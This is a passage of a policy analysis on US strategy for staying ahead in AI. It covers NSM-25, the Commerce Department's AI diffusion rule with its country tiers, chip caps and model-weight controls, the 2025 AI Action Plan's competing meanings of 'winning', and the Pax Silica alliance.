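Owen Daniels of CSET thought the norms could also serve as costly signals to allies and competitors that the United States intended to develop military AI responsibly. He thought it was not yet clear whether competitors would believe the signals or make similar commitments. One of these norms, in the framework that the White House published alongside NSM-25, bans agencies from removing a human from actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. If China adopted the same ban, the competition would be safer, but both countries would still have as much reason to compete.

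Few outside experts asked where the lead was supposed to end. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) collects comments from ten specialists for the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. The worries in its summary are all about how the American government would use AI: vague definitions, weak accountability, narrowly drafted prohibitions and too much reliance on the technology.

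### The strategy the State Department was to write

Section 5(c)(i) set a task that could have filled the gap. Biden gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for advancing international AI norms, in coordination with the Pentagon and other agencies. The strategy was to cover relations with allies and work in bodies such as the United Nations and the G7, and to include "guidance on engaging with competitors". This is the only passage in the public text that mentions engaging with a rival. Bill Drexel of CNAS connected it to the difficult question of what to do about China, whose AI talks with the United States had so far produced no tangible action.

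Biden specified in detail which American and international documents the norms should match, but said nothing more about competitors. Officials could have met the requirement for guidance with only a list of topics for future talks. They could also have set out what the United States would offer China for accepting limits on AI, or what Chinese conduct would make a large lead less necessary.

The 120 days ended on 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office. Allen and Goldston noted, as did the American Institute of Physics (AIP), that a new president would be in charge by the time many of the deadlines arrived, whoever won the election. Only two of the tasks with a fixed number of days were due before the inauguration, and both were to set up committees, one on buying AI and one to coordinate the agencies' chief AI officers.

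Buchanan later told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming* (2025), that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office and that its successor would have to address. That fairly describes the parts of NSM-25 on testing, staffing and procurement. On relations with rivals, the memorandum only ordered that a document be written.

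The State Department does not appear to have published the strategy. Biden had not required publication, so officials may have written one and kept it internal. They would have had trouble following his instructions, because he wanted the norms to be as consistent as possible with his 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked a month before the deadline. In January 2025, Shaw considered which parts of NSM-25 Trump might keep. He discussed bias, safety, foreign threats, infrastructure and talent, but did not predict what would happen to the norms strategy.

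The instruction remained in force until Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026. The State Department published an AI strategy in September 2025, but it concerned the department's own use of data and AI. According to BABL AI's *State Department Unveils Enterprise Data and AI Strategy to Transform U.S. Diplomacy* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the strategy essential to ensuring that the United States "remains the dominant force in artificial intelligence".

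## What world would the AI diffusion rule have built?

NSM-25 did not specify the size of the American lead and said little about where other countries would stand. Less than three months later, the Commerce Department put numbers on both in the diffusion rule. The rule set out how much advanced computing power buyers in most of the world could have, who could own it and what they had to promise in return. Companies never had to comply with the rule, but it gives a fairly detailed picture of who would hold the world's AI while the United States stayed ahead.

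### Three groups of countries

The October 2022 controls focused on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's full text, extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to every country, with exceptions for trusted buyers. The requirement applied to chips that scored 4,800 or more for "total processing performance" (TPP), the measure used in 2022, and to some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area.

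The most favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies headquartered there could buy as many chips as they liked for use within the group. They first had to certify, among other things, that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group.

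The most restricted group was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Officials would continue to deny export licences for them by default.

The remaining 120 or so countries fell in between, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. This middle group included Poland, a NATO ally, as well as India, Israel, Switzerland, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

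Officials said a country in the favoured group needed government measures to stop advanced technology being diverted to others, and an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use AI in the shared interests of the United States and its allies. A company's nationality mattered as well as the location of its data centre. A Polish company's data centre in Germany could not use the exemption, and a Chinese company's data centre faced a presumption of denial wherever it was.

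### How many chips a country could have

Commerce gave each middle-group country a total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. Officials would presume approval for licences up to that amount and refuse them beyond it.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that developers widely used to train large models at the time, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. The allocation therefore comes to

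790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900,

or about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027.

This was a ceiling on the total stock, so a country could not buy 50,000 each year. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count, and a chip that broke or left the country could be replaced. India and Iceland had the same ceiling. The limit was set in processing power, so a country that bought chips twice as fast as the H100 could have only 25,000 of them.

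A government could raise its country's cap by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. Commerce would then add the country to a published list and increase its allocation by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100s. A company could prompt talks on these assurances by naming the right foreign officials in its licence application. The list was empty in the 25 February 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

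Small orders needed no licence. Any one buyer outside the embargoed group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, as long as the exporter sold directly to the buyer and notified the Commerce Department. These orders would not have counted against a country's cap, which applied only to licensed chips. Thirty companies buying the maximum could have brought 51,000 H100s into one country in a year, more than its cap allowed over three years.

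So the cap limited how much computing power any one buyer could concentrate in one place, as training a frontier model requires, more than it limited how much a country could have. That limit fits the officials' stated purpose of controlling large clusters of chips while leaving ordinary trade alone.

### Two kinds of approved operator

A company that wanted more could apply for one of two kinds of validated end user status, which the American government gave to data-centre operators it had vetted in advance.

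Universal operators had to have their headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners. A single approval let them build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their advanced computing power in the favoured countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American operators also had to keep at least half of their advanced computing power in the United States.

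An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four such countries to reach the 250,000 limit. The 70,000 is more than the 50,000 that all the buyers in a country together could have obtained under ordinary licences. A middle-group country could thus have hosted a good deal of computing power fairly easily, provided that an American or allied company owned it.

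These shares applied only to companies that wanted universal status. An American company that built only in the United States and the 18 partner countries could use the ordinary exemption and ignore the 50% floor. The big cloud companies, which sell computing power around the world, had the most reason to accept the floor.

National operators could come from any country outside the embargoed group, but needed a separate approval for each country where they built. Their allowance was scheduled to grow from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.064 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. Several national operators could work in the same country, each with its own allowance, and none of their chips counted against the country's cap.

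| Route into a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer | 1,700 | Each calendar year |
| Individual licences | 790 million per country | 50,000 | Total for 2025 to 2027 |
| Individual licences, with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 | Total for 2025 to 2027 |
| National operator | 633 million, rising to 5.064 billion, per company and country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Quarterly steps to 2027 |
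| Universal operator | 7% of the company's total in one country, 25% in all of them | Depends on the company | No end date |

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it set each step of the schedule to allow a cluster "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. The schedule therefore implies that officials expected frontier training to take about 120,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026.

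This lead has a stated size, and it resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected, with a lag of one year instead of roughly four. But Commerce offered it to countries that were not rivals, and only to operators that accepted its terms. A country that relied on ordinary licences had a fixed cap. By the officials' own forecast, the largest training cluster would have been more than six times that country's entire three-year allocation by early 2026.

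The terms required an operator to remove Chinese-made advanced chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, report investors from embargoed countries, and account for its chips twice a year. Server rooms could not have windows. National operators also had to give the US government a list of their current and potential customers and explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. One provision required an agreement between the two governments for national status, while another said only that the United States might seek one. If either government ended such an agreement, the operator could lose its status.

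### The control on model weights

Limits on chips do little good if a rival can copy a finished model. So for the first time, Commerce also required a licence to export the weights of some models. It used training computation as a stand-in for capability and set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

The rule's technical notes show how to count them. Running one piece of training data through a simple network takes about two operations for each of the model's *N* weights. Working backwards to correct the weights takes about four more. Training on *D* pieces of data therefore takes

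6 × *N* × *D* operations.

A model with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion pieces of data, which for a language model are words or fragments of words.

On paper, a middle-group country could have reached the threshold. All 50,000 of its H100s, working together at 40% of their rated speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. However, validated operators could not train such a model outside the favoured countries without permission. The control on weights also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules, so a developer in Abu Dhabi might have needed an American licence to send its own model to a customer.

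Officials would by default deny requests to send model weights to companies from outside the favoured group. Companies from inside it could store weights in a middle-group country if the site met strict security standards. The rule put no new restriction on using a model remotely, through an app or a programming interface, so people in Warsaw or Nairobi could keep using the best American models, though local companies could not normally hold the weights.

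The control had two exemptions. The first covered open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Officials knew of none above the threshold, and judged that for the time being the benefits of openness outweighed the risks. The second covered any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since no one would have reason to steal it. A closed model would therefore stop being controlled once an open model overtook it. This applied whoever published the open model, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened American controls on American companies by releasing a strong enough one.

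### A ranked map of computing power

The officials presented these provisions as a way of managing risk, and did not describe the resulting distribution of AI as a goal. Together, the provisions would have put the largest clusters and the most powerful closed models in the United States and 18 partner countries. The middle group would have had smaller clusters, or larger ones that belonged to American and allied companies or to local companies under American supervision, and would have used the best models as a customer. China and the other embargoed countries would have got neither the chips nor the weights. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, likewise says that the rule was meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

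If that is an end-state, it is an unusual one, because everyone in it would keep advancing. Middle-group operators would get today's frontier clusters a year from now, but the frontier would have advanced by then, so they would improve every quarter without changing rank.

This order seems to have served both security and American primacy. The caps and security standards make sense as protection against smuggling to China. The 50% floor is harder to explain that way, because it stopped an American company with universal status from putting most of its chips in Britain and Japan, countries that Commerce trusted enough to exempt from caps. Officials did argue that any export carries some risk of theft, even to an ally with good controls, and that the risk may be greatest at the frontier. But they let a British company keep all of its chips in Britain, so the floor looks more like a rule for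 keeping the centre of the industry in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was making no changes to its strict rules for rivals. Neither its explanation nor the licensing provisions describe an assurance, a security standard or a change in conduct that would qualify an embargoed country for chips. The restricted group was based on US arms embargoes, so a country could in principle leave it if the United States lifted its embargo. China has been under one since 1989.

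Movement between the other groups was easier to imagine. A middle-group government could double its cap by giving assurances, and its companies could win national status. But the licensing provisions did not set out how a country could apply to join the 18 partners. Commerce could add a country by amending the list, and the two tests gave some idea of what it would look for, but the term "ecosystem" was too vague for a government to tell whether it had passed.

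The rule had scheduled adjustments but no exit condition for the system as a whole. The country caps and the national operators' schedule ran to the end of 2027, and Commerce was to review later allocations every year with the State, Energy and Defense departments. It declined to set figures beyond 2027 because security needs, world politics and the industry were all changing. The worldwide licence requirement, the shares for universal operators and the 10^26 threshold had no end date. Officials stated that the licensing policies would continue to apply without a new regulation.

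### A standing purpose in the 2018 statute

Commerce could hardly have promised an end to the effort, because the law it was working under set an open-ended aim. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies the Bureau's licensing powers, Congress declared that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors". The act also requires officials to keep evaluating how export controls affect that leadership.

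The same statute also has the narrower purpose of restricting goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm American security. That purpose could stop applying to a country that disarmed or became an ally. The leadership clause would still apply, because a friendly country can also overtake the United States.

The leadership clause can also support looser controls, because a control that costs American companies too many sales can make them fall behind. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the clause partly to justify loosening the rule, arguing that American developers might need large clusters abroad and had to be able to store models near their foreign customers. Critics of the rule would soon cite American leadership too, but to argue for the opposite conclusion.

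### The case for the rule

The officials mainly argued that a licence requirement covering only China would not catch goods that went through a third country. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips that they could not import directly. Model weights posed a greater risk, because a thief could copy them instantly and nobody could get them back. A terrorist group that obtained the weights of a powerful model might permanently have that model's abilities, without the safeguards that a developer builds into a public service.

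The AI diffusion rule also argued that releasing the technology in stages would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and develop "safety mitigations", before the largest clusters and most advanced weights spread around the world. NSM-25 had only suggested using a lead this way, while the rule gave the lead a rough length, about twelve months for the national operators. But the schedule didn't depend on that safety work, and the allowances would have gone up each quarter whether or not anyone had found the risks of the last generation or fixed them.

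The third argument was that the system would give other countries a reason to cooperate. Before the rule, a company in Poland could buy chips without promising anything. Under the rule, the company could have bought far more than its country's basic cap by meeting American security standards. This would have given Washington some influence over data centres abroad and information about where the chips were.

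### The objections

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia and other companies opposed the rule from the start. Chip designers and cloud companies lobbied against it for months. According to TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports*, which cites the technology news site The Register, they warned that customers facing tight limits and paperwork would turn to Chinese suppliers.

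The strength of this objection depends on what Chinese suppliers could deliver. Customers cannot switch to Chinese chips if too few are available, and in early 2025 the controls on chipmaking equipment were meant to keep the supply low. But the rule would have strengthened the incentive, in about 120 countries at once, to build an alternative. The ban on Chinese equipment for approved operators also made it difficult to buy from both American and Chinese suppliers. A company that could not meet the American terms therefore had less to lose by buying only from Huawei.

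The Commerce Department under Trump argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". That is accurate for a country like Poland, whose companies had not previously needed a licence to buy the chips the rule covered. It is less clear for Saudi Arabia. Exporters had needed licences to sell those chips there since 2023, so the rule would have brought the country a published allocation as well as a ceiling.

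The ranking fitted awkwardly with the European Union's single market, in which companies are supposed to be able to build wherever they like. Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group. A French cloud company could have bought unlimited AI chips for a data centre in Lyon, while a Polish competitor in Kraków would have had to apply for a licence or a special status. Gertz's warning that American controls push countries to build their own AI applies more strongly here.

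These objections concern how the rule treated friendly countries and customers. A critic could accept all of them and still want the largest possible lead over China, with no plan for ending the competition.

### Withdrawal without a worldwide replacement

Commerce announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, before the comment period closed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) lists 67 public comments in its online record for the rule.

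The Bureau of Industry and Security said that, besides causing diplomatic damage, the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. In another statement quoted by Jenner & Block, it called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one that would ensure "American AI dominance". Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, described the new approach as a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. This approach would drop the ranking of friendly countries, at least in its published form. It would still aim to keep the United States ahead and exclude adversaries, and the announcement did not say how an adversary might become a trusted country.

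On the same day, Commerce acted against the alternative supply that the chip companies had warned about. Nextgov reported that under new guidance, using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. In its own announcement, the Bureau used milder language about alerting industry to the risks of using the chips.

Formal repeal took another eighteen months. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, Commerce promised to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework for deploying American AI abroad. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), from the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March. Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked GAO whether the 2025 announcement counted as a rule, and GAO responded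 with a decision in May 2026. GAO noticed that Commerce had published two versions of the announcement, saying in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one. As late as 26 August 2026, the regulations as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile still included instructions for exporters on applying for chips under a country's allocation.

The rule of 19 November 2026 removed most of this. Morrison Foerster says Commerce returned to the earlier licence requirements, which cover countries the United States lists for national security, missile technology or arms embargo reasons. Commerce also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Poland is on none of these lists. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in the five added countries without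 a licence if the exporter reports the sale.

The rules on remote access changed in a similar way. Under the diffusion rule, buyers in the favoured countries had to promise not to rent any company from outside the group enough computing power to train a model above the threshold. The November rule instead requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

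Commerce has therefore replaced a worldwide system with a longer list of suspect destinations and a control aimed mainly at Chinese customers. It has not issued the worldwide framework it promised in 2025, although the administration has a separate programme to promote exports of American AI. The controls have also become somewhat less predictable. The diffusion rule cited the statute's demand for transparent and predictable rules, and published its caps three years ahead. The new rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) in *Time*.

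## What does winning mean in the 2025 AI Action Plan?

The Trump White House released its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July 2025, ten weeks after Commerce announced the end of the diffusion rule. The release took place at a Washington summit called "Winning the AI Race". The plan contains more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as the main staff drafter. Three Trump advisers signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the office's director; David Sacks, the special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser.

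The 2025 AI Action Plan uses "winning" to mean at least four different things, and gives no date or test for determining whether the United States has won.

### The line about dominance

The Plan opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It does not say where the quotation comes from.

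One plausible source for the line about dominance is a public letter from March 2025. In *Letter to Michael Kratsios*, Trump (2025) followed the example of Franklin Roosevelt, who sent his science adviser a list of questions near the end of the Second World War. Trump asked how the United States could secure its position as the "unrivaled world leader" in critical technologies, and wrote of maintaining "our technological supremacy". The sentiment is similar, but the line itself is not in the letter.

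Trump had used the line two months earlier, in an executive order on a much narrower subject. Executive Order 14177, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), set up a panel of up to 24 advisers. The line comes from the order's opening section, which explains why the president needs scientific advice.

The Plan quotes Trump with an ellipsis after "artificial intelligence", omitting "quantum computing, and advanced biotechnology". The next sentence still begins "Breakthroughs in these fields", although AI is the only field left. The cut does not reverse Trump's meaning, since AI was on his original list. But under the order's wording, a country might be dominant overall while coming second in one of the three fields, whereas in the Plan dominance depends on AI alone.

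The quotation has a second cut, without an ellipsis. It ends with a call to harness American innovation but omits the methods listed in the order, which were empowering entrepreneurs, unleashing private creativity and reinvigorating research institutions.

Under the order, the council of advisers will close on 23 January 2027, two years after the order's date, unless the president extends it. The order sets no time limit on the dominance the council was to advise on.

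### What Trump ordered dominance for

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Under its one-sentence policy section, the United States is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving this, which became the AI Action Plan.

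Officially, then, dominance is a means to competitiveness, security and human flourishing, which depend on it to different degrees. Competitiveness is by definition relative to other countries. Security depends partly on what rivals can do. Human flourishing does not require any country to be behind, because a new drug cures as many Americans if a Chinese laboratory has it too. Trump did not explain how dominance would bring about any of the three, or how much dominance each would require.

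The AI Action Plan's introduction, written by President Trump's advisers, says that winning the race will bring a golden age of flourishing, competitiveness and security "for the American people". It keeps the three purposes Trump gave but narrows who would benefit.

The AI Action Plan says that Executive Order 14179 called for America to retain dominance "in this global race", but the order never mentions a race. The change matters because people expect a race to end, whereas a country can stay dominant indefinitely.

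The two orders and the Plan also leave it unclear whether the United States already has the dominance it seeks. "Sustain and enhance" implies that it does, and "achieve and maintain" that it does not yet. On a single page, the Plan's infrastructure chapter describes a path to AI dominance that depends on building more power stations, then warns against foreign technology that could undermine American AI dominance, which implies the country already has it. This may just be loose political prose, but officials who cannot tell whether they have won would also struggle to recognise when they could stop.

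### Four meanings of winning

The first meaning of winning is coming first in a race that ends. "Just like we won the space race," Trump's advisers wrote, the United States and its allies must win the AI race. The space race had an unusually clear finish. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out, and in July 1969 television viewers could see that the Americans had landed. Six years later American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft in orbit and shook hands. The Action Plan names no comparable goal that would mark the end of the AI race. Schmidt's commission had rejected the comparison to the space race in 2021.

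Much of the Plan is about a second kind of winning, which is holding a position. America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", remain the leading pioneer of new breakthroughs and maintain its global military preeminence. These aims are open-ended, because each has to be met again every year. Being "unchallenged" requires even more than a lead, since it depends on what rivals attempt as well as what they achieve. A rival can mount a challenge at any time, so this aim can never be declared complete. It recalls the Pentagon's 1992 draft, which sought to deter competitors from even aspiring to a larger role.

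America's AI Action Plan also treats winning as a matter of scale. It says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It does not explain the mechanism, which is familiar in computing. Developers write software for the chips and models that most customers have, customers choose the chips and models with the most software, and everyone finds it expensive to switch. A standard established this way can outlast the advantage that created it, so of the four meanings of winning, this one is the most likely to leave a lasting result. Even so, another country could later build a larger ecosystem.

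The fourth meaning is prosperity at home. The introduction promises new materials and medicines, well-paid jobs and the reading of ancient scrolls, and calls the combination an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. A government could set and meet targets for much of this, such as a level of income or a number of new drugs, but the Plan sets none. Several countries could also have such a renaissance together, so it doesn't fit well with the idea of a race.

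Of the four meanings of winning, only the race to a finish could end by its nature, and the Plan describes it in the least detail. Holding a position could never be complete. The other two could be, if someone set a threshold and accepted that reaching it was enough.

The AI Action Plan does recommend ways to measure the competition. It recommends that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies keep comparing how fast the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries adopt AI, and adjust their own efforts accordingly. It also recommends that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, assess American and adversary models and "the state of international AI competition". This is an improvement on NSM-25, which ordered only a single study of the American industry's advantage. Officials who did this work would know fairly well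 where the United States stood, but the plan doesn't define what position would count as winning.

### "An enduring global alliance"

The third pillar of the AI Action Plan, on diplomacy and security, comes closest to describing a use for the lead. The Plan states that the United States leads the world in building data centres, in computing hardware and in models, and that it must turn this advantage into "an enduring global alliance" while preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

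Using a technological lead to build lasting ties is a sensible idea. The lead can shrink within months, but contracts, technical standards and data centres full of American chips last longer. With such ties, the United States might not need to stay far ahead for ever. A lasting alliance would also be at least part of an end-state.

The Plan opens membership to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". This is more generous than the diffusion rule, which divided countries into three ranks and set caps on chips. Under the Plan's terms, members would buy the American AI stack in deals that meet American security requirements. They would adopt American export controls and would not "backfill", meaning sell an adversary what American companies may not. They would also stop adversaries from supplying members' defence industries or buying controlling stakes in them.

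One recommendation calls for shared controls that cover existing American restrictions and "all future controls", so a member would be agreeing to rules that the United States had not yet written. An ally that sold the goods American companies were barred from exporting could face secondary tariffs, which punish a country for its trade with a third one. It could also face the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which the United States uses to claim authority over goods made abroad with American technology. The alliance is voluntary for a country that wants American chips and has little to sell to China, but much less so for the Netherlands or Japan, which make chipmaking machines.

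The Plan excludes adversaries but doesn't define the term or describe how a country could stop being one. The introduction names no rival. China appears by name only in the later chapters, for example as the country that has expanded its electricity grid while American capacity stagnated. Outside readers still understood the rival to be China. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025), published in *Lawfare*, summed up the policy as a quest for supremacy in the race with China.

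Kratsios had complained about free-riding three months before the Plan, when he told an audience in Austin that the United States had subsidised Chinese growth for 30 years and should stop (The Washington Times, 2025). He blamed China's rise on "decades of feckless American leaders".

Yet the Plan also encourages a form of free-riding by calling for government support of open-weight models, which Chinese companies and the Chinese army can download as easily as anyone else. The Plan says these models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and so have "geostrategic value". This choice is defensible, but it shows that two of the Plan's meanings of winning conflict, because an open model enlarges the American ecosystem and also gives away part of the lead.

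The third pillar's chapter on testing describes one other use for a lead. Because America is ahead, the dangers in its best models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have, so the government can prepare for them early. As with the testing under NSM-25, this requires only a short lead. The plan also assumes here that rivals will soon have what America has now, which is hard to reconcile with unchallenged dominance.

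### The export programme

The same day, Trump signed an order on exports, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which gave Commerce 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. *Promoting the Stack*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington research group, connects the order to the Plan's recommendation that Commerce collect industry proposals for complete packages of AI technology.

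The programme works through groups of companies. Each group proposes a package with five layers:

- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security measures
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming

The companies must name the countries or regions they want to sell to, explain who would build, own and run the data centres, and list the federal help they want. Commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and Kratsios's office. The chosen companies get priority access to government loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk, and money for feasibility studies.

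A foreign government has no formal role in the programme and cannot apply to it. It becomes involved when an American-backed consortium names it as a target. The order does not list eligible countries, but every package must comply with export controls, which keeps out the countries those controls are meant to exclude. Because the programme requires all five layers, it is poorly suited to a country that wants only some of them, such as one that wants American chips but its own model.

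The order's opening section gives two reasons for spreading American technology, standards and "governance models" around the world: to strengthen relationships with allies and to "secure our continued technological dominance". Taken together, the Plan and the order are circular, because the United States uses its lead to build an alliance in the Plan and uses exports to allies to keep its lead in the order. If the alliance exists to preserve the lead, it cannot also be the lasting condition that the lead was meant to create.

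The policy section adds a measurable aim of reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. It does not specify how low that dependence should be, and it does not treat dependence on American AI as a problem.

### Pax Silica

The State Department took up the idea of an alliance in December 2025 with a grouping called Pax Silica, from the Latin for peace and the mineral used to make silicon. Representatives of seven countries signed its founding statement in Washington on 12 December, and officials from Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD attended as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

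| Date | Step | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| January 2026 | First new members | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| June 2026 | Second summit, with a separate statement on AI policy | Ten new countries joined that week; the European Commission signed the Declaration for the EU |
| August 2026 | Membership count | 25 signatories to the Declaration and 35 to the AI statement |
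| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |

The August figures come from *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. By this count, the alliance has grown from seven members to 25 in eight months.

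The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to fairly little. It is about two pages long and relies on mild verbs such as recognise, encourage, support and seek. The signatories "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to the full range of AI technology. They want to reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers and to coordinate against dumping, which is selling below cost to drive out competitors. On sensitive technology, they "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies". Each country therefore keeps its own export controls, whereas the Plan wanted allies to adopt the American ones.

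The Declaration does not mention American leadership or dominance, and it names no adversary. It ends with the hope of an "economic security order" based on trust, complementary technologies and shared interests. This is vague, but it describes a lasting condition and so is closer to an end-state than anything in the Plan. The Declaration includes no procedure for admitting new members and does not describe how the order would deal with countries outside it.

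Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who launched the initiative, gave more specific terms in a January 2026 conversation that appears in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Partners would have to agree with Washington on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. He did not want to integrate supply chains with a country and then read that a foreign military owned its biggest port. He described the approach as "trust but verify", with fairly strict standards and technical safeguards. But he rejected a purity test over past business with China, because a country that applied one "would quickly run out of friends". Asked about mineral-rich states that are friendly with Beijing, such as Kazakhstan and Vietnam, he indicated that those ties would probably not rule them out.

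He also said that the United States was involved in every project and that the other members wanted it that way. When his interviewer asked whether they might one day make agreements among themselves, he replied, "Why not?"

The June 2026 statement on AI policy carried out another part of the Plan. Its signatories committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This is the American "governance model" that Trump's export order was meant to spread. In January Helberg had complained that the EU regulates too much, but thought the EU could work with Washington on economic security. The European Commission gave secure supply chains and opportunities for European business as its reasons for signing in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), published during the summit.

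The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 deals with protecting technology, the more demanding half of the Plan's alliance. The photograph in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) shows officials from ten countries, fewer than half of the August membership. Countries may be more willing to cooperate on supply chains than to accept restrictions, although Washington may also have chosen to start with a small group. The ten countries accepted no immediate trade restrictions. *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up five working groups on strategic technologies and critical infrastructure.

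Funding and construction have moved more slowly than the signing of agreements. In early December 2026, Bureaucracy Times described a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and asked how the governments would finance and monitor them (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a planned Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026).

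Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists the usual criticisms that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it better placed than other groupings of its kind. The initiative may have grown because it is non-binding, so governments risk little by signing. Members could also leave as easily as they joined, so the alliance would last only while American technology remained worth having.

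American officials deny that the initiative is meant to exclude anyone. At its launch, the State Department described it as a partnership that benefits everyone and is "not about isolating others", in a statement quoted by The Tribune. Helberg said that it was an America strategy, not a China strategy. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in Beijing's Science and Technology Daily, called the ten signatories "an exclusive small circle" blockading the AI supply chain. The founding text excludes no country by name. But Helberg spoke of opponents who had weaponized supply chains and of one country with a long record of dumping, and he never said how that country could become a partner.

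### Market share as victory

Helberg also gave the fullest definition of winning that any official has attached to the Plan. He called for "a comprehensive victory across three critical fronts". American companies must produce the best technology, American-led systems must be "the global default", and the supply chains that support both must be secure. He equated the second front with market share, so excellent technology that nobody uses would not win the race. "We want everyone on the American stack," he said, and compared AI to an app store, where the one with the most apps wins.

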